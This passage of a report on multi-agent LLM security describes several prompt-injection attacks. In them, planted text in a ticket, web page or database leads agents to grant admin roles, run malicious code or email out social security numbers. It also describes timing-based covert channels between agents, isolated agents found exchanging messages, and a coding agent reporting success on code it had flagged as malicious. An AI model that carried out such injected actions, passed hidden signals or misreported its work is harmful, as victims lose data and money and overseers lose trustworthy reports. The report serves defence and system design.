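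SEAgent partly addresses this problem for memory. After each round, it clears the agents' contexts so that hostile text can't remain there unnoticed. It stores past user requests and tool results, along with the source of each one. For each new request, a language model chooses which entries to bring back, but it returns only their numbers and can't rewrite the entries themselves. The software then adds the original sources to the new graph. For example, if an agent recalls last week's email, the email tool appears on the route again.

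This may reduce utility. On API-Bank, average correctness was 68.3% with the memory system and 73.0% with an ordinary agent, a difference Ji and colleagues regard as modest. On tasks with two tools, correctness was 50.0% with the memory system and 74.4% with the ordinary agent.

Other shared stores need similar care. A developer can list every folder, table and log that more than one agent uses, then remove access that no task requires. For instance, the payer does not need to read the error log. Where agents must share a store, each entry should have a label naming its source, and no agent should be able to change that label.

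Agents can also communicate without writing any text. If one agent can choose among eight delays before it sends a message, and another can measure the delay, each message can carry three extra bits. *AgenticOS* (2026) proposes a gateway that pads outgoing messages to hide their size and controls when they leave. This reduces how much information agents can pass through message size and timing, but it slows communication somewhat.

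Signals of this kind work only if both agents take part, so most firms should deal with shared folders and logs first. But agents may find and use a channel without an outside attacker. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages and files.

A developer can look for such channels by placing a harmless, unique phrase in the reader's mailbox and searching the other agents' contexts for it over the following weeks. If the phrase appears in the payer's context, some route lets text through. The search won't detect a reworded message or a signal sent through timing, so a negative result doesn't prove that the agents are isolated.

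## How role separation fails and how it is repaired

An agent without a tool for changing records can still get them changed if another agent will do it on request. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes this as a confused deputy failure. Language models are especially prone to it, according to the paper, because developers generally don't train them to question the authority behind a prompt. In that case, splitting the tools between agents changes which agent carries out a harmful action but doesn't prevent it.

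### Agents that find each other by default

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to run help desks and other internal services. Its Now Assist agents can work together even if no developer has linked them in a workflow. When one agent can't finish a task, an orchestrator looks for another that can. In November 2025, the security company AppOmni published tests of this feature.

An agent could find another if the language model supported discovery, both agents belonged to the same team, and the second agent was discoverable. All three conditions were met by default. When an administrator published agents to the same chat channel, the platform put them in one team and made them discoverable, often without the administrator realising it.

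Aaron Costello of AppOmni tested two agents that ServiceNow supplies. One reads and categorises help-desk tickets, and the other can read, create and update records. Only an administrator could use the channel where they ran. Costello created a user who could open tickets but not read anyone else's, and put a prompt injection in one of that user's tickets. When the administrator's agent processed the ticket, it brought in the agent that can change records, and the contents of a restricted ticket ended up in the low-privileged user's own ticket. In other tests, the agents gave a malicious user the administrator role or emailed information out of the system. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

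The agents ran with the administrator's rights because the administrator had started the task. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in Now Assist AI agents* (2025) explains that each component's access check uses the identity of the component directly before it. If an administrator starts the chain and every agent runs under its user's identity, each later check uses the administrator's identity, not that of the person who wrote the ticket.

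The Hacker News reported that ServiceNow told AppOmni the behaviour was intended and later clarified the risks in its documentation. ServiceNow's position is fair to the extent that customers control the settings and the access checks worked as described. But customers can't decide whether two agents should be on the same team if they don't know that they already are.

AppOmni sells a product that monitors these agents, so it benefits if customers worry about them. AppOmni also gives no success rate. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue of agent products, classes the finding as "risk research, not an incident report". But ServiceNow's documentation supports AppOmni's account of whose access rights the agents use.

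The safer settings limit which agents can find each other and what they can do without a person:

| Setting | Default | Safer choice |
|---|---|---|
| Teams | Agents on the same channel share a team | A separate team for each task |
| Tools that change records or send email | Chosen for each tool | Supervised, so a person approves each action |
| Override that makes supervised tools autonomous | Off | Leave it off |
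| Agent discovery in the Virtual Agent chat | The router decides | Off, if the chat only has to answer questions |

The last two defaults come from ServiceNow's *Now Assist AI agents reference* (2025). AppOmni acknowledges that separate teams don't remove all risk, because an attacker may still be able to use all the capabilities of the agents on one team. If the ticket reader and the record agent must share a team, the record agent needs supervision.

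ServiceNow also offers role masking, which limits the roles an agent can use when it runs as its user. With masking, an agent that reads tickets could work for an administrator without having an administrator's powers. Masking doesn't apply to an agent with its own fixed identity. Such an agent may have more rights than its user and could disclose data the user isn't allowed to see, as happened with John's churn analysis. Running the agent as its user prevents this, but in AppOmni's tests the same setting let an agent act on a stranger's text with an administrator's rights.

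Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a tool for building agents, has a similar setting called Connected Agents. According to Zenity Labs, whose parent company also sells agent security, the setting can open an agent's knowledge, tools or topics to every other agent in the same environment. eSecurity Planet's *Copilot Studio Feature Enables Silent AI Backdoors* reports that it is on by default and recommends checking every agent for it. Without that check, a team that has restricted who can use its email agent may still be giving agents it doesn't know about access to the email tool.

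### Orchestrators that trust status reports

An orchestrator usually relies on a specialist's own report to determine whether the specialist has finished, failed or run into a problem. In *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025) tested what happens when hostile content influences that report, using three open-source multi-agent frameworks: AutoGen, Crew AI and MetaGPT. In the main experiment, a user asked the system to look at a web page that caused a specialist to report a false error. While trying to resolve the error, the system used an agent with permission to run code to execute the attacker's program.

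This happened in 45% to 64% of trials, averaged across models, depending on the framework and how it coordinated its agents. The range is approximate, since simple averages of the paper's rates for each model run from about 49% to 77%. Earlier kinds of prompt injection succeeded in at most 1% of trials.

The individual models were often safer than the systems built from them. The systems using GPT-4o never ran malicious code when a user directly asked them to, but ran it in 58% to 90% of trials when the request arrived through the web page. In several Crew AI runs, the coding agent recognised the code as malicious and wrote warnings into it, but then reported success to the orchestrator, which told it to run the code.

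The researchers also tried to steal data through Crew AI, using GPT-4o or the smaller GPT-4o-mini in each role. In all four comparisons with the same specialists and type of attack, the theft succeeded more often with GPT-4o as the orchestrator. The researchers suggest that stronger orchestrators carry out multi-step attacks more reliably.

### Newer models and conflicting reports

The Cornell experiments used GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 models, so their rates are a poor guide to current systems. *Trust the Brand, Lose Control* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tests a related weakness in newer models, including GPT-5.6-Sol and Kimi-K3. Its benchmark, TrustFork, gives an orchestrator four subagents. Three serve the user, and the fourth has a private goal that makes it ignore a risk, follow an attack or seek more authority. The orchestrator can't change files itself, so only a subagent it has authorised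 can make changes.

In the study's runs where another subagent had contradicted the risky one, the orchestrator still took the risky subagent's advice or let it act 72.0% of the time on average. The rate ranged from 48.0% to 100% across 16 combinations of model and harness. GPT-5.6-Sol's rates were 48.6% and 55.4%.

These percentages seem to describe a small part of the benchmark. Mao and colleagues count 760 runs, out of 27,826 valid ones, in which a subagent kept its authority despite a contradiction. A language model also judged the runs, though its judgements agreed fairly well with experts' judgements on a sample of 96. The figures aren't comparable with the Cornell rates, because TrustFork gives the subagent its bad goal directly, whereas the Cornell specialists were honest agents misled by a web page. The figures suggest that newer orchestrators still have trouble deciding which report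 to believe, but they don't show how often a false error report would lead a 2026 system to run malicious code.

The timing of a correction mattered more than the number of subagents consulted. When the orchestrator had to consult all four subagents, it adopted unsafe advice in 33.5% of the tasks where a subagent had given some, down from 63.8%, but the share in which the risk spread through the system fell by only five percentage points. The risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the orchestrator changed course before the first action, compared with 56.5% when it did so afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

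### A leak despite correct access control

The Cornell systems had few safeguards. *OMNI-LEAK* (Naik, Culligan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether proper access control would solve the problem, using an orchestrator and two specialists, a database agent and a notification agent that sends email. The database had a public table and a private one containing employees' social security numbers. The database agent could read the private table only when a privileged user was using the system. For anyone else, it couldn't even detect that the table existed.

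The attacker, for example an entry-level employee, lacked that privilege but could get text into the public table. Later, a privileged user asked an ordinary question, such as which department a colleague worked in, and the database agent read the attacker's text along with the answer. In a successful attack, the database agent then retrieved the private numbers, and the orchestrator passed them to the notification agent, which emailed them to the attacker.

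Naik and colleagues ran 3,000 trials on each of five models, using ten attacks and three database sizes, with attackers who either knew or didn't know how the database was organised. Four of the five models leaked data at least once. The ranges in the table cover the six combinations of database size and attacker knowledge, with 500 trials each. The researchers report the average number of queries needed to produce a leak, rounded up, so the percentages are approximate.

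| Model | Queries per leak | Trials that leaked data |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 4 to 9 | 11% to 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9 to 20 | 5% to 12% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17 to 56 | 2% to 6% |
| o4-mini | 500 in one combination, no leaks in five | 1 of 3,000 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | No leaks | 0 of 3,000 |

Even a low leak rate can matter if people use the system often. Naik and colleagues calculate that at one leak per 500 queries, a company of 100 people could lose data within five days. They seem to assume that each person makes one query a day, that everyone has access to the private data, and that every query brings in the attacker's text, so a real leak would probably take longer.

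Claude Sonnet 4's result also depended on the rest of the system. When it was the orchestrator and GPT-4.1-mini ran the specialists, data leaked once every 6 to 16 queries. The researchers found that GPT-4.1-mini paraphrased the injected instruction in a way that hid its purpose, so the orchestrator never saw the original. A firm that uses its best model as the orchestrator and cheaper models as specialists may lose much of the better model's resistance.

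The access control worked correctly in every successful attack. The privileged user had permission to read the private table, so the database allowed the query. Checking the user's identity stops an employee from using an agent's rights, but it did not help here because the attacker used a legitimate user's rights. A question about someone's department needs only the public table, so a harness that limited the database agent to that table before it read any records would have blocked the private query. Naik and colleagues did not test such a limit.

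### The check that was missing

In these cases, the powerful agent acted for a legitimate requester on instructions that came from somebody else. Costello's agents served an administrator but followed instructions in a ticket. The orchestrator passed the notification agent instructions that originated in a database entry. In the Cornell experiments, an agent ran code to finish the user's task, but the idea of running it came from a web page. Checking who is asking can't detect this problem unless the system also records where the request originated.

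*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) requires every agent's authority to be traceable to a person who granted it. The leak in *OMNI-LEAK* could meet that requirement, because a privileged user had started the session. A longer chain of credentials doesn't necessarily help, because the record also has to connect each action with something the person asked for.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Conflux*, show why a better model can't fully replace such a record. Suppose an agent reads the same request twice, once written by a manager authorized to approve the action and once by an attacker. If the model has no trustworthy information about who wrote the request, a fixed rule based only on what the model sees must give the same answer both times. It will either allow the attacker's action or refuse the manager's.

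None of the three studies of these failures tested a full repair. AppOmni recommends settings without reporting how well they work, and the other two leave defences to future research. Most of the evidence on repairs therefore comes from other sources.

### Fixed routes

The simplest repair is for the developer to decide in advance which agents can call each other, and for the harness to enforce those limits. For example, an agent that reads tickets could return its summary to the user but be unable to call the agent that changes records. ServiceNow's separate teams are a rough version of this, since agents on the same team can still find each other.

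Running agents in a fixed order isn't enough to prevent attacks. In one AutoGen configuration, the agents took turns in a preset order instead of waiting for an orchestrator to choose the next one. Attacks through a web page still succeeded in 58% of trials, about as often as with the flexible orchestrators. Attacks through a local file succeeded in 77%, compared with 67% and 70% with the flexible orchestrators. The agent that ran code still got its turn and could see part of what the others had done. For a task that only requires reading, the order should leave that agent out.

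Fixed routes also can't stop an attack that uses the route the task needs. If a manager asks the system to look up a figure and email it to a colleague, the database agent and the notification agent both have to take part. Some attacks need only one specialist. In another version of the *OMNI-LEAK* experiment, the attacker wanted the private numbers copied into the public table. GPT-4.1-mini did this once every 12 to 42 queries even when the database agent worked alone. The remedy for this attack is a database account that can't both read the private table and write to the public one.

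### Authority tied to the request's origin

Conflux limits an action to what everyone who influenced it would be allowed to do. The system records the author of each piece of information that reaches the agent. Before an action, software outside the model looks up the current permissions of all those authors and allows the action only if every one of them has the necessary permission. For the ServiceNow test in which agents gave someone the administrator role, the check would look like this:

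```
Influenced by:   administrator, ticket author
Action:          assign a role

May the administrator assign roles?    yes
May the ticket author assign roles?    no

Decision:        refuse
```

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt prove that no action can exceed the permissions of any recorded author, provided that the system checks every action, keeps accurate records of who influenced it and looks up current permissions. This holds even if no one recognises a ticket as an attack. Keeping the records accurate is the difficult part. If a specialist summarises a ticket and the harness lists only the specialist as the author, the system doesn't check the permissions of the ticket's author.

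The basic rule also restricts only the kind of action, not its details. If an entry-level employee may send email, the rule by itself would let that employee's text influence an email containing social security numbers. Conflux has separate checks for an action's arguments and for disclosure, and *OMNI-LEAK* shows why a firm would need them.

The rule can block a lot of legitimate work. Once an agent has read a ticket, it can do only what the ticket's author could do, but a help desk's job is to do things that ordinary users can't. Similarly, a supplier has no right to make payments from a customer's account, so reading its invoice would stop the payer agent from paying it. An agent can sometimes avoid the problem by completing its privileged work before it reads anything from outsiders. For invoices, the payer agent can read the sealed grant from the approval service instead of the supplier's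 email.

Buckley and Schroeder de Witt tested their rule on simplified models of the system, and their AgentDojo runs involved only reading. They therefore have no results for agents that take real actions, and they don't claim that agents remain useful under the rule. The closest approach that does have such results is SEAgent's data labels.

### Untrusted reports and identities

An orchestrator can treat a specialist's report as a claim that needs checking. The harness can often supply the status itself. For instance, it can detect whether a file-reading tool returned a file or an error, and no text inside the file can change that. When only the specialist can judge the status, the developer can limit it to a few fixed answers, such as "finished", "failed" or "refused". A failure should then lead to another attempt by the same agent or a question to the user, and never to giving the work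 to an agent with more power.

One agent's refusal also has to apply to the whole system. In one AutoGen run, the coding agent refused to produce malicious code, so another agent wrote it and the code executor ran it. If the harness had ended the task at the refusal, the second agent could not have written the code. None of the three studies tested fixed statuses, although Jacob and colleagues' typed messages worked well against injected instructions in other tasks.

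Mao and colleagues tested whether the orchestrator should know which model runs each subagent. Orchestrators tended to favour subagents that appeared to belong to their own model family. When the researchers reversed the family labels, the share of tasks in which the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response rose from 25.9% to 74.6%. In the paper's worked examples, the models behind the subagents changed along with the labels, so the labels may not explain the whole increase.

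The researchers then tried three repairs with one orchestrator, Minimax-M3: hiding the labels, proving they were genuine, and requiring a check before any file change. The table shows the average harm at the end of a task, measured on the paper's scale, where higher is worse.

| Repair | OpenCode | OpenClaw | Pi |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.6 | 16.7 | 20.6 |
| Labels hidden | 18.1 | 14.4 | 22.1 |
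| Labels proven genuine | 24.1 | 16.9 | 23.4 |
| Check before action | 17.3 | 17.7 | 21.6 |

Hiding the labels improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of harness and measure, and Mao and colleagues call it the most consistent repair. But final harm fell in only one of the three harnesses and rose slightly in the other two. Proving identities increased harm in all three, probably because it made a risky subagent more credible, even though a genuine identity, like a valid delegation token, doesn't make a request a good one.

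The required checks had mixed results, partly because a check needs evidence. Under OpenClaw, only 20.0% of tasks returned a safer answer to the orchestrator, compared with 65.6% under OpenCode, and checking made six of the eight measures worse under OpenClaw. Checking also increased the average time per task under OpenCode from 153 to 341 seconds.

### Checks at the powerful specialist

The checking agents in TrustFork could be wrong about what they read, but ordinary software at the powerful specialist's tool can apply a rule that doesn't depend on their judgement. For example, a notification tool could accept only addresses from the company directory, which would have blocked the outside address used in *OMNI-LEAK*. A tool that runs code could refuse any file that came from the web during the task. The payer's sealed grant already allows such a check.

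Naik and colleagues recommend a filter or monitor before and after every exchange between agents, with immediate alerts to a person, but did not test this. Filters can miss a paraphrased instruction, just as the orchestrator missed one that GPT-4.1-mini had rewritten. They seem more useful alongside a fixed rule than in place of one.

Where no fixed rule is possible, a person can approve the action, as in ServiceNow's supervised mode, if there are few enough requests for them to read. Each request should show the sources that influenced the action. An administrator who sees only "Assign the administrator role to this user" may assume that a colleague asked for it. They are more likely to refuse if the request also shows that the action was prompted by a ticket the same user wrote.

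## What separation costs and when one agent is enough

In the four-agent supplier system, an invoice goes from the orchestrator to the reader and back, to the matcher and back, and then to the payer, which makes five handoffs before payment. A single agent could do the same work in one context. Splitting the work adds model calls, delay and maintenance, and it loses information.

### Calls, tokens and delay

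Each agent has its own instructions, tool list and task description, which the model has to process in every loop. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that sends subagents to search for information in parallel. In Anthropic's data, single agents used about 4 times as many tokens as chat conversations and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many as chat, so multi-agent systems used nearly four times as many tokens as single agents.

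*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) measured token use in software development as the number of agents grew. Token use per agent was lowest at around eight agents, but total use, which is what the firm pays for, kept rising.

Separation can save time if the agents work at the same time. Anthropic cut research time by up to 90% on complex queries by running subagents and tool calls in parallel. But its lead agent waited for each group of subagents to finish, so one slow search could hold up the whole system. Parallel agents don't help with a single invoice, because the matcher can't start until the reader has finished. A firm can process many invoices at once by running several copies of a single agent.

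### Errors at handoffs

Suppose each of the five handoffs transfers the right information 98% of the time, and the failures are independent. Both are assumptions. The chance that all five succeed is:

0.98⁵ ≈ 0.90

If each of five handoffs succeeded 98% of the time and failures were independent, about 10 of every 100 invoices would go wrong somewhere. If software caught and corrected half of the errors, each handoff would succeed 99% of the time and all five about 95% of the time. Real failures tend to cluster, since an invoice with an odd layout may cause several errors, so the same number of errors would affect fewer invoices. A single agent can also misread an amount, so separation accounts for only part of the 10%.

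The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) lists four kinds of handoff failure: data gap, referential drift, signal corruption and capability gap. In the invoice system, the reader might leave out the currency, the matcher might look up the wrong order, €4,800 might become €48,000, or the orchestrator might give the matcher a task it has no tool for. A schema check would catch the missing currency but not the wrong order.

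Later agents can also make a weak result look stronger. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a chain of agents that gave a confident probability because the later stages didn't check whether the earlier ones had found any substantial evidence.

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri and Pan, 2025) collects 1,642 records of runs from seven multi-agent frameworks and identifies 14 types of failure. Problems in the system's design accounted for 44.2% of failures, misalignment between agents for 32.3%, and poor checking of the result for 23.5%. The systems failed on 41% to 86.7% of tasks, depending on the framework. The study used older models, and its count of multi-agent failures doesn't show how many a single agent would have avoided.

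Checking each agent's output is not enough, according to *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), because components can interact to produce failures that none of them shows alone. The firm would also need to check the final result, for example by comparing the bank statement with the approved invoices every evening.

When a payment goes wrong, somebody has to find the agent and the step responsible. Anthropic's users reported that agents missed obvious information, and the company's engineers couldn't see why until they recorded every step. Agents may also behave differently when an engineer repeats a run. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) lists several methods just for finding the responsible agent and step, including a model trained partly on deliberately injected faults.

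Separating the agents also adds maintenance. If the firm decides to check tax numbers on invoices, a single agent needs a new rule and a test. With four roles, the developer has to change the reader's output format and the matcher's instructions, then test them together. Anthropic can't update all its running agents at once, so it runs old and new versions side by side for a while. A firm that relies on message formats for security would have to make sure both versions enforce them.

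### What the performance studies compared

On some tasks, separation improves results enough to justify these drawbacks. In Anthropic's internal research test, a Claude Opus 4 lead agent with Claude Sonnet 4 subagents outperformed a single Opus 4 agent by 90.2%. But the multi-agent system also used more tokens, which may explain much of the gain. On BrowseComp, a public test of finding obscure information on the web, Anthropic found that token use alone explained 80% of the variation in performance.

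In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave single-agent and multi-agent designs the same number of reasoning tokens to answer questions that required combining several facts. With 500 tokens, single agents averaged 39.0% correct, compared with 37.6% for a chain of agents and 38.0% for agents that debated. Multi-agent designs did better than single agents with 100 tokens, but that was too few for useful reasoning in either design. The budget excluded prompts, so it didn't count the tokens agents read in each other's messages.

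Tran and Kiela give a theoretical reason for the result. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context and M a message that one agent writes from that context. The data processing inequality states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the amount of information that one thing gives about another. An ideal agent with the full context could always write the same message itself and make the same decision from it, so it can do at least as well as one that sees only the message. Real models use long contexts imperfectly, and Tran and Kiela expect multi-agent designs to become competitive when a context is long or full of distractions.

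The inequality applies to an ideal agent that can't be misled, so it doesn't settle the security question. A real agent's full context may include an attacker's instructions, which a security boundary is meant to filter out.

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs on six benchmarks, using models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All five designs had the same tools and total reasoning budget. The table compares the single agent with the orchestrated design.

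| Task | One agent | Orchestrator and subagents | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | +80.8% |
| Web research | 31.8% | about 32% | +0.2% |
| Common business tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% | −1.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | 50.6% | −3.1% |
| Command-line work | 34.4% | 27.8% | −19.2% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | −50.3% |

In the financial tasks, agents could study news, company filings and operations separately before the orchestrator combined their findings. The Minecraft tasks were much less suited to this division of work. To craft one object, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and finished in three steps. The orchestrated system assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see.

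On the business tasks, which are probably closest to in-house work, separating the orchestrator from the specialist agents made almost no difference to success. Across all six benchmarks, the orchestrated design succeeded 46.3% of the time, compared with 46.6% for the single agent, but it took an average of 27.7 turns instead of 7.2.

Kim and colleagues suggest that adding agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks. This is at best a rule of thumb, because the separate effect of adding agents was not statistically significant in the regression behind it. The interaction used to derive the threshold also lost significance once the analysis accounted for similarities among results from the same benchmark. On command-line tasks, a single agent's success rate was below the threshold, but adding an orchestrator still made results worse.

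Giving the specialists cheaper models to save money can hurt both performance and security. On the web research benchmark, orchestrated teams did better with strong specialists and a weak orchestrator than the other way round. In the *OMNI-LEAK* experiment, a strong orchestrator lost much of its resistance to injected instructions when its specialists were weak.

These studies measure performance, and none tests whether separation limits an attack. Kim and colleagues gave every design the same tools, but a secure system would withhold tools and information from some agents, so it could perform worse than these figures suggest.

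### Cognition's objection

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, published *Don’t Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) on its blog. Yan argued that parallel agents make conflicting decisions because none of them sees all the others' work. In his example, two agents build parts of a copy of the game Flappy Bird. One makes a background in the style of Super Mario, the other makes a bird that doesn't match it, and a third has to combine them. Yan recommended sharing each agent's full history with the others, or preferably using a single agent.

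Anthropic published its account the next day. Willison had been sceptical of multi-agent systems but wrote that the account had persuaded him. Kellogg (2025), in *The Case Against Multi-Agents*, saw no real conflict between the two companies because Yan had proposed a second model to compress the history of a long task, which Kellogg counted as a multi-agent system.

Ten months later, Yan (2026) reported in *Multi-Agents* that some multi-agent designs now worked at Cognition, provided that one agent made all the changes and the others advised or reviewed. By the company's own figures, Devin's code reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each change that Devin proposes, and about 58% of them are severe. The reviewer worked best when it shared no context with the agent that wrote the code, partly because models make worse decisions as their context grows.

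Yan's original advice to share full histories is incompatible with a security boundary, because a full history carries any hostile text to every agent. His later design for code review is easier to secure because the reviewer starts with a clean context and doesn't need the first agent's history, although the code it reads may contain an injection. Letting only one agent make changes doesn't create a security boundary by itself, since that agent, Devin, can also read untrusted text.

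### Three ways to pay an invoice

The invoice system shows what a firm could gain from separation. In all the designs below, the bank pays only the 300 suppliers on record, and only an employee can change a supplier's bank details. The harness also starts a fresh context for each email, and the payment service accepts one payment per email.

The first design is one agent with tight tool limits. It can pay up to €5,000 alone, and the bank holds larger payments for a person. In the second, the same agent needs a clerk's approval for every payment. The third has four roles, and the clerk again approves every payment. Each approval produces a sealed grant, which the payer uses.

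| Design and agent | Tools | Data | Credentials | Permitted messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tight limits: one agent | Read email, look up order, look up supplier, submit payment | One email, purchase orders, vendor records | Read mailbox and records; pay up to €5,000 | "Paid", "held" or "failed" to the clerk |
| Approval first: one agent | The same, plus request approval | The same | Read mailbox and records; pay only with a grant | Invoice fields to the approval service; "paid" or "failed" to the clerk |
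| Four roles: orchestrator | Assign work, request approval | Invoice status | Assign work only | Email or invoice numbers to the specialists and the approval service |
| Four roles: reader | Read email, submit fields | One email | Read mailbox | Invoice fields to the harness; "accepted" or "rejected" to the orchestrator |
| Four roles: matcher | Look up order, look up supplier | Invoice fields, purchase orders, vendor records | Read records | "Match" or "mismatch" to the orchestrator |
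| Four roles: payer | Collect grant, submit payment | One grant | Use grants issued to the payer | "Paid" or "failed" to the orchestrator |

To compare them, assume the firm receives 100 invoices a day, 10 exceed €5,000, and each approval takes two minutes. Each tool request takes one model call, and every agent needs one more call to finish. The agent with tight limits makes 5 calls per invoice, and the agent that asks for approval makes 6. With four roles, the orchestrator makes 5 calls and each of the three specialists makes 3, for a total of 14.

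| | Tight limits | Approval first | Four roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls per day | 500 | 600 | 1,400 |
| Approvals per day | 10 | 100 | 100 |
| Time spent on approvals | 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Largest payment one manipulated email can cause without a person | €5,000 to a supplier on record | None | None |
| Records open to the agent that reads the email | Purchase orders and vendor records | Purchase orders and vendor records | None |
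| Agent identities to maintain | 1 | 1 | 4 |

The token bill may rise less than the number of calls, because each specialist has a shorter context than the single agent. The €5,000 limit applies to each email, so the account also needs a daily cap. A criminal would gain from such payments only by controlling a supplier on record or colluding with one.

In this comparison, separation protects the money no better than approval does. In both designs, the payment service refuses to pay without a grant, and a careless clerk could approve a false invoice. If the firm let the matcher's answer release small payments automatically, the four-role design would need only 10 approvals a day, but a manipulated email could again cause a €5,000 payment. The attack would have to pass through the invoice fields first, so it would probably succeed less often than against a single agent.

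Separation does protect the records, but that matters little while none of the agents can send data outside the firm. It would matter more if a developer later added a tool for replying to suppliers. A single agent with that tool would have all three parts of the lethal trifecta. If the developer gave the tool to the separate reader instead, a manipulated reply could disclose only what was in that one email.

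### Ordinary code for the payment

The messages in the four-role design are so narrow that most of its agents have little to decide. The orchestrator takes the same steps for every invoice, and the payer only collects a grant and submits it. Ordinary code can do both jobs and compare the invoice fields with the purchase order, so only reading the email requires a language model.

The reader would make 3 calls per invoice, or 300 a day. The program would pay invoices of up to €5,000 if the supplier and amount matched an unpaid order and the warehouse had recorded the delivery. It would send the rest to the clerk. If we also assume that 20 invoices a day needed the clerk, the approvals would take 40 minutes a day.

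A manipulated email could then cause the firm to pay a genuine debt early, but not to pay for something it had never received. This protection depends on accurate purchase and delivery records that none of the agents can edit. The design uses fewer model calls than the other three and far fewer approvals than the two that require a clerk every time.

The program can't interpret a partial delivery or a disputed price. If 60 of the 100 invoices were irregular, the clerk would be back to two hours of approvals. OpenAI notes that an agent can adapt when information is incomplete, so the firm could then add one that investigates mismatches and drafts an explanation for the clerk but has no power to pay.

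### When separation is worth the cost

A firm can estimate the most that separation could save in a year:

saving ≤ hostile emails × share that succeed × loss per success

In the OpenClaw experiment, about 2.8% of the recorded attacks succeeded against a single agent. If the firm received 100 hostile emails a year and each successful attack cost €5,000, perfect separation would save at most €14,000 a year. If each successful attack cost €200,000, it would save up to €560,000. The number of emails and both losses are assumptions, and the result depends heavily on the attacker's skill. If half of the attacks succeeded, losses would reach €250,000 a year even with a cap of €5,000 per attack. Still, the calculation gives a reason to cap losses first, since a cap is often cheap and reduces how much any later safeguard can save.

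Separation is most useful when an agent needs both untrusted content and private data, and no simple rule or manageable number of approvals can control what data it sends out. Suppose the firm wants to assess a new supplier. A single agent would have to read many unfamiliar websites as well as the firm's confidential contracts. An instruction hidden on one of those sites could make the agent put contract terms into a web address it requests. The firm can't list every useful website in advance, and nobody wants to approve hundreds of page requests.

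Two agents would solve most of this problem. A researcher searches the web without access to the contracts, and an analyst reads the contracts and the researcher's notes without access to the web. The employee should write the research questions, because questions from the analyst could reveal contract terms. False information on a website could still distort the analyst's report, so the employee has to check important claims.

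This task also suits several agents for performance reasons, because research agents can search in parallel and each return a short result. Anthropic found that its multi-agent system did best on questions with several independent directions and was poorly suited to work in which all agents need the same context.

A single agent is usually better for work whose steps depend closely on one another, if it reads only trusted material or if limits outside the agent keep the possible loss acceptable. Even an agent that reads only trusted material needs those limits, because it can make mistakes without being attacked. Ordinary code is better than any agent for an action with a complete and stable rule, such as paying an invoice that matches a delivery.

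*Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (2025) recommends comparing designs that differ by one agent to weigh the added benefit against the added overhead. In the invoice system, having a separate agent read the email keeps hostile text away from the records and the bank. Adding another model to carry messages between that agent and a payment program would lead to more calls and failures, with no obvious benefit.

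### When staff avoid the limits

The comparison so far assumes that employees use the system. OpenAI warns that controls which make legitimate work difficult can push people towards less governed tools. It gives no figures for how often this happens, but the coding-agent users who switch off permission prompts behave in the same way.

A clerk who has to spend more than three hours a day on approvals might upload invoices to a personal AI account, or let a browser assistant use the clerk's bank login. That login may allow much larger payments, and payments to new accounts. If the clerk handled even 5 of the 100 daily invoices this way, the design of the approved system would no longer limit the firm's worst possible loss.

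The firm can make this less likely by choosing, from the designs whose worst effect is acceptable, the one with the fewest interruptions. OpenAI recommends that when the system refuses a request, it should show operators which limit applied and what evidence would justify an exception. For example, a clerk who sees "amount exceeds the order by €200; attach the revised order" knows what to do next, but one who sees only "payment refused" may look for a workaround.

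The firm should also look for work that has moved outside the system. It can compare the invoices that arrive in the mailbox with those the system processes, and the system's payments with the bank statement. If the statement shows payments that the system didn't make, the accounts manager should ask the staff why before adding another restriction.
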